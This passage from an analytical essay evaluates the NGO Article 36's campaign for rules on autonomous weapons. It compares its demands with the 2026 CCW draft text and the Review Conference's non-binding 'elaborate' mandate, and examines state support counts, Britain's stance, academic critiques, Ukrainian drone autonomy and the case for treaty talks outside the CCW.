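The text's scope is broad, as Article 36 wanted. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last afternoon that the description of the weapons depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. A system is covered if people specify a class of targets and it chooses among the members. The chair distinguished this from a case in which people have picked out a specific group, such as a particular formation. This is close to Moyes's distinction between a "what" and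 a "where and when", although the text allows states to change the description later.

The prohibitions, however, stay close to the American-led model. The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits the use of systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits using a system if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack "as required by IHL". This provision is the closest to Article 36's ban on uncontrollable systems, but the ICRC read the same provision in the July 2026 draft as an application of the existing rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate went further, saying that the paragraphs containing "must" only reflected obligations each state already had.

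One of Article 36's more specific ideas appears in the drafts in a weaker form. In 2019 the organization wanted to prohibit systems whose target profiles change after activation without human approval. The December draft says only that states "should" ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. In the September debate, transcribed by the United Nations, delegates disagreed about how firm such measures were. The ICRC called the main ones a minimum for every autonomous weapon, while Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

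The drafts contain no ban on targeting people. In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to add one, covering any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or with a target profile that represents people. The first part of this wording comes almost directly from the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, for example by attacking soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also warned that such weapons could be used in law enforcement, or by criminals and terrorists.

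The ICRC also wanted to limit attacks on objects. Earlier drafts had restricted autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, but the July version did not. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying children by the afternoon, and a weapon using a target profile cannot be relied on to detect the change.

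Docherty also wanted the prohibitions to cover systems that target people, but told delegates that this could wait for negotiations. The priority that week was to save the existing text. Diplomats and campaigners described late changes that were mostly deletions and weaker wording, and the chair mentioned no new ban in a summary a week later, according to the United Nations transcript. The adopted report is therefore very unlikely to contain one.

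The table compares what Article 36 asked for in May 2024 with this outcome. The last row includes the November 2026 decision, in which states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal status open (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

| Article 36's request in 2024 | Position in 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad scope that includes missile defences without banning them | Description based on what a system can do, open to later change | Largely |
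| Ban on using autonomous weapons to target people directly | Absent from the drafts, with no sign that the adopted report added it | No |
| Ban on systems that users cannot understand and control | Ban on use when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as existing law requires | Partly |
| Duties to understand the system, assess the context, and limit area and duration | Control and human judgment required for legal compliance, with supporting measures; explicit predictability and reliability requirements deleted | Partly |
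| Binding treaty, negotiated where no single country can block it | Non-binding report, followed by a mandate for an instrument of unsettled status, still by consensus | No |

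## Why is there still no binding treaty, and does that count against Article 36?

States have no binding treaty on autonomous weapons mainly because they discuss one in the CCW, where any opponent can block it. At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, most parties wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, without deciding whether it will be binding. Article 36 could hardly have changed Russia's position, so the veto alone is weak evidence against the organisation. What Article 36 and its partners asked for, and how long supporters of a treaty stayed in the CCW, are more open to criticism.

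### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts was due to expire at the end of 2026, so the conference had to agree on a new one or let the talks lapse. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, which would have allowed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Both accounts are detailed but not neutral, because Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that advocates for international law.

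The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. It argued that international law already governs warfare and that guidelines would be enough (Reuters, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, The Straits Times, 2026). In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over the six months to September, and two others said that Washington had formally approached at least six governments for support.

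Russia had announced no position before the conference, but it objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued informally to get round the veto, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR.

By Thursday evening delegates had put the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark text still in dispute. Løvold tracked the wording through the next day and night. On Friday afternoon it became a mandate for a "framework protocol", which was odd because the convention is already a framework for protocols. Supporters of a treaty then fell back on an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and later dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus,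 an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. The head of its delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected that this was a tactic to make other states give all the concessions.

The CCW group's 2023 mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and its new mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument. The change from elements to a whole instrument probably matters more than the change of verb. "Elaborate" is ordinary treaty language. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which states adopted five years later. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW's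 specifies only an instrument, which could turn out to be a protocol or a set of guidelines. States have therefore moved from writing elements to writing a full text, but its legal force is still as open as it was in 2023.

The mix of prohibitions and regulations may also survive the deletion of those words. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which weapons states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

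The consensus rule gave Russia a veto. It also put pressure on governments that wanted a treaty. Unlike governments content with existing law, they would lose something if talks collapsed, namely the process itself. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving empty-handed. The rule also makes it hard to know how many governments shared Russia's objection. According to two EU diplomats cited by Stanciuc, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had also resisted binding rules. None of them had to cast the deciding veto while Russia was refusing to negotiate at all.

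The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" (press release reposted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty (Associated Press story in ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots had told states beforehand to reject any mandate for less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources". The governments that shared its aim accepted a weaker mandate anyway, presumably because they would otherwise have had none.

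### What the counts of support measure

Supporters of a treaty often cite votes in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It adopted another in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and another in December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a new text by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions.

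These totals have barely changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2026 they called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", though that wording does not require the instrument to be binding. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but was one of five states to oppose the 2026 one, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

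The campaign's own counts of state support address that question more directly. The main source is Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots took another count midway through the Review Conference and published it as *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining (October 2026) | Votes on asking the CCW to negotiate an instrument of unspecified legal force |
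| 130 states (September 2026) | General support for a binding instrument, expressed at any time since monitoring began |
| 98 states (November 2026) | Support for a binding instrument, as counted by the campaign during the conference; may include states merely open to one |
| 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties (September 2026) | Readiness to negotiate from the draft elements |

The lowest figure, 76, is the most useful for judging whether talks could start, because it measures support for a particular text. It is a modest majority of the CCW's 128 parties. Some of the 76 had never explicitly backed a binding instrument, so they are not simply the most committed of the 130. The 76 also supported versions of the text from before the deletions of early September, and a few might be less keen on what was left.

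The most active delegations were also more divided than the total number of supporters suggests. Automated Decision Research found that of the 26 countries that spoke most at the March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. In a body that works by consensus, a state that attends every session and objects to particular words has far more effect than one that endorses a joint statement.

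Reuters reported that around 100 countries at the conference supported binding rules, close to the campaign's figure. Roughly three-quarters of the parties therefore seem to have wanted a protocol or been willing to accept one. This majority is an achievement for the coalition as a whole, but none of the counts shows how many governments Article 36 persuaded.

### Britain as a test case

Britain is a fairer test of Article 36's ability to persuade than Russia. The organisation is British, and in its 2013 paper it asked the government to commit to meaningful human control, explain what that involved, and support a treaty.

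The government has moved a little on the first two points and hardly at all on the third. Its 2022 promise of "context-appropriate human involvement" was more specific than the minister's 2013 assurance, but it didn't set a minimum for each attack. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged ministers in *Proceed with Caution* to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but they declined. That year Britain also joined the United States in proposing articles based on existing law.

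Accounts of what Britain wanted in November 2026 differ. Before the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that Britain, Germany and France were proposing negotiations on an instrument that might or might not be binding, The Straits Times reported, which would place Britain among the governments seeking a compromise. After the conference, EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, the United States and Israel were among those resisting binding rules, while France favoured a "hybrid document" and Germany an "international instrument".

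Both accounts could be accurate. A proposal that does not settle whether rules would be legally binding can lead to a treaty or be a polite way to avoid one, and Britain may have taken a harder line in closed meetings than in its written proposal. Both accounts are second-hand, one from a campaigner and one from unnamed diplomats. But neither describes Britain asking for a binding protocol, which Article 36 wanted it to do.

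Public opinion doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Løvold reported a poll by Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, in which 94 per cent of the Britons questioned favoured one. That support may be shallow, and few people base their vote on this issue. Britain's military ties to the United States probably matter more to ministers than public opinion does. Still, Article 36 spent thirteen years working on the government it knew best without winning that government's support for a binding treaty, and consensus rules cannot explain that.

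### Did the campaign copy the wrong model?

The best-known academic criticism of the campaign is *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), by the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer. They compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and argued that it had adopted a strategy better suited to those weapons. Earlier campaigners could point to a recognisable object, show that it caused unacceptable or indiscriminate harm, and ask states to ban it. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to many weapons. Autonomous weapons also had few known victims in 2021, and their military advantages looked large.

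Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to talk less about a category of weapon and more about the human role in using force, and to seek a positive obligation to keep human control. They also thought human dignity was a stronger argument than the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters, because better technology could undermine that claim.

Article 36 had already done much of this. By 2014 it had called for a positive obligation of human control, and its 2019 paper on targeting people relied partly on arguments from dignity. The criticism therefore applies better to the coalition's early demand for a pre-emptive ban than to Article 36's proposals, and in November 2019 the coalition also moved to a general obligation with prohibitions and regulations. However, Article 36 belonged to that coalition and shared responsibility for a public message about "killer robots" that encouraged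 people to picture a distinct kind of machine.

Later events also raise doubts about the criticism. By 2026 most of the recommended changes had been made and a large majority of states supported rules, but there was still no treaty. The better strategy may have come too late, after governments had settled their positions. More likely, no argument would have been enough while Russia and the United States saw little to gain from new law and could stop others from negotiating it in the CCW.

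### Rules made by use

Another objection is that campaigners concentrated on treaty texts while armed forces were settling the matter in practice. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss made the underlying argument that standards of appropriate conduct form when militaries develop, test and use weapons, as well as through the open debate and lawmaking that scholars usually study. If enough armed forces treat a small human role as normal, diplomats may later have to negotiate around an existing standard.

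Ukraine's attack drones show how this can happen. Jamming often breaks the radio link between pilot and drone on the final approach, so developers added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way without the link. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of such attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

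By Article 36's tests, this weapon is not especially troubling. A person chose the particular vehicle moments earlier, using fresh information, and the drone has little time or space to go wrong. But the pilot can't call off the attack after the link fails. Soldiers and engineers ended human control at that point because it worked, without any agreement in Geneva that they could. The same jamming gives them a reason to let software find the target as well. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute pointed Reuters to media reports that fully autonomous systems had already seen early use in Ukraine. Activists told the Associated Press that there had been a few such deployments but no widespread rollout. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Stanciuc.

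This makes delay damaging for Article 36. States banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them, and time is running out to do the same for autonomous weapons. A treaty may still be possible, because many armies had stocks of anti-personnel mines when their governments agreed to give them up. It is also unclear what a nine-person organisation could have done about drone warfare in Ukraine. The argument counts more heavily against a strategy that accepted slow progress in the CCW in the hope that every military power would eventually agree.

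### The case for leaving the CCW

After the November decision, Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold likewise concluded that states serious about rules would have to pursue them outside the convention. In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark also argued that disarmament has succeeded before during periods of geopolitical hostility.

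There are good precedents for negotiating a treaty outside the CCW. In 1996 CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines without banning them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, which they signed in Ottawa in December 1997. Cluster munitions are an even closer precedent. A CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on them in November 2006, Norway started a separate process, and states adopted a ban in Dublin eighteen months later. For nuclear weapons, a majority in the General Assembly convened a conference that adopted a prohibition treaty in 2017 by 122 votes to 1.

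Outside the CCW, supporters could restore the requirements that were dropped in September 2026, such as predictability and reliability, and add the ban on targeting people that Article 36 and the ICRC want. They would no longer have to give up provisions to keep Russia in the talks.

Critics usually object that the states with the most advanced weapons would stay out of a treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the treaties on landmines or cluster munitions, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. Article 36 answered in 2013 that a treaty would stigmatise autonomous weapons and so restrain outsiders too. Recent events only partly support this. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and five European states that felt threatened by Russia gave notice that year that they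 were leaving the landmine treaty. Stigma seems to restrain governments less when they think they may soon have to fight.

A treaty without the military powers could still bind many countries that might otherwise buy or build these weapons, and give campaigners a legal standard to hold others to. How much it would achieve depends largely on states between the military powers and the treaty's supporters, such as Britain, France and Germany. All three joined the landmine and cluster munition bans, so those treaties covered some substantial armed forces. None of them was asking for a binding protocol in November 2026, and they seem unlikely to follow Austria or Brazil into a process that the United States opposed.

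Article 36 saw the problem early. In 2014 Nash wanted the option of a vote, and the organisation's 2024 submission called for negotiations in which no single country could block a treaty. It had also argued in a 2013 briefing paper for banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear-armed states. Article 36 therefore can't fairly be accused of treating the CCW as the only possible route. But an NGO cannot convene a treaty conference, and by the time the Review Conference met, no government had taken on that role, as Canada and Norway once did. The 163 states that backed the October resolution voted for negotiations within the CCW, so their votes don't show that they would follow a government that started talks outside it. The new mandate may make hesitant states less willing to negotiate elsewhere, because until 2028 they can point to a process already under way.
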